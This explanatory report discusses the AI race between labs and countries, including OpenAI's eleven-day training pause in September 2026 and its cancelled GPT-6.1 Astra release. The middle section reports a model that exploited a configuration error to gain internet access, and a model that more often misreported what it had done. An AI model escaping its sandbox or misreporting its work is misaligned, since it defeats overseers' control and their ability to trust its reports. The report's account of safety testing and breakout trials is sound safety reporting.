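A government could set a target for the lead by estimating how long the necessary safety work would take and how quickly followers would advance in the meantime. Without such a target, it cannot tell whether a seven-month lead is enough. Better security and tighter chip controls can lengthen the lead without making the leader's AI more dangerous, whereas speeding up AI self-improvement adds to the risk that the extra time is meant to reduce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses Amodei's later proposal for a speed limit on such self-improvement.

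President Trump sees less room for restraint. Kumari quotes him saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that countries should not give up safety rules to win this race, because they would be trading lasting safety for a few months' advantage. He thinks AI capabilities spread too quickly for a lead to last, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. He also argues that good rules often help innovation.

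Abiri's figures appear to come from Stanford's AI Index for 2025, so they end when the gap was close to its narrowest, before it widened again later that year. Even if leads last only months, as he argues, that weakens the case for racing only if takeoff is slow. In a three-month takeoff, a four-month lead could be decisive. But so fast a takeoff would also leave hardly any time to correct a mistake, which is a different reason to avoid racing.

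### What happened to OpenAI after September 2026?

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026 after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

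In the same month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at long tasks, but more often misreported what it had done. The cancellation was separate from the pause in training, which did not affect this model.

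About six weeks later, on 9 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra's record ECI score by 5 points. The pause can explain very little of that gap, because at the recent rate of 14 points a year, 11 days of progress amount to about 0.4 points.

The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra could explain more. OpenAI would have kept the record if it had released the model and the model had scored above 174, but no public score exists. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, pauses and the cancellation delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Even a three-month delay would account for only about 3.5 points.

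Anthropic was also a strong competitor before this happened. It had held the record from June until early September. On 17 September, before the pause began, Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the race, although he was judging its business as well as its models (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). OpenAI's releases did not become noticeably less frequent. GPT-6.2 Astra was out by early December, about three months after GPT-6 Astra, whereas OpenAI's two previous record-setting models had come out more than four months apart.

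Cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra probably hurt OpenAI's public position more than its research. Customers had to wait for a better model, but OpenAI kept what it had learned and, InfoCity reports, planned to use Astra as the basis for further training and new models.

OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases". If Anthropic slows down by a similar amount, the lag between the two need not change. Developers in China or elsewhere that don't slow down would then gain on both, unless much of their own progress depends on the leaders' new models.
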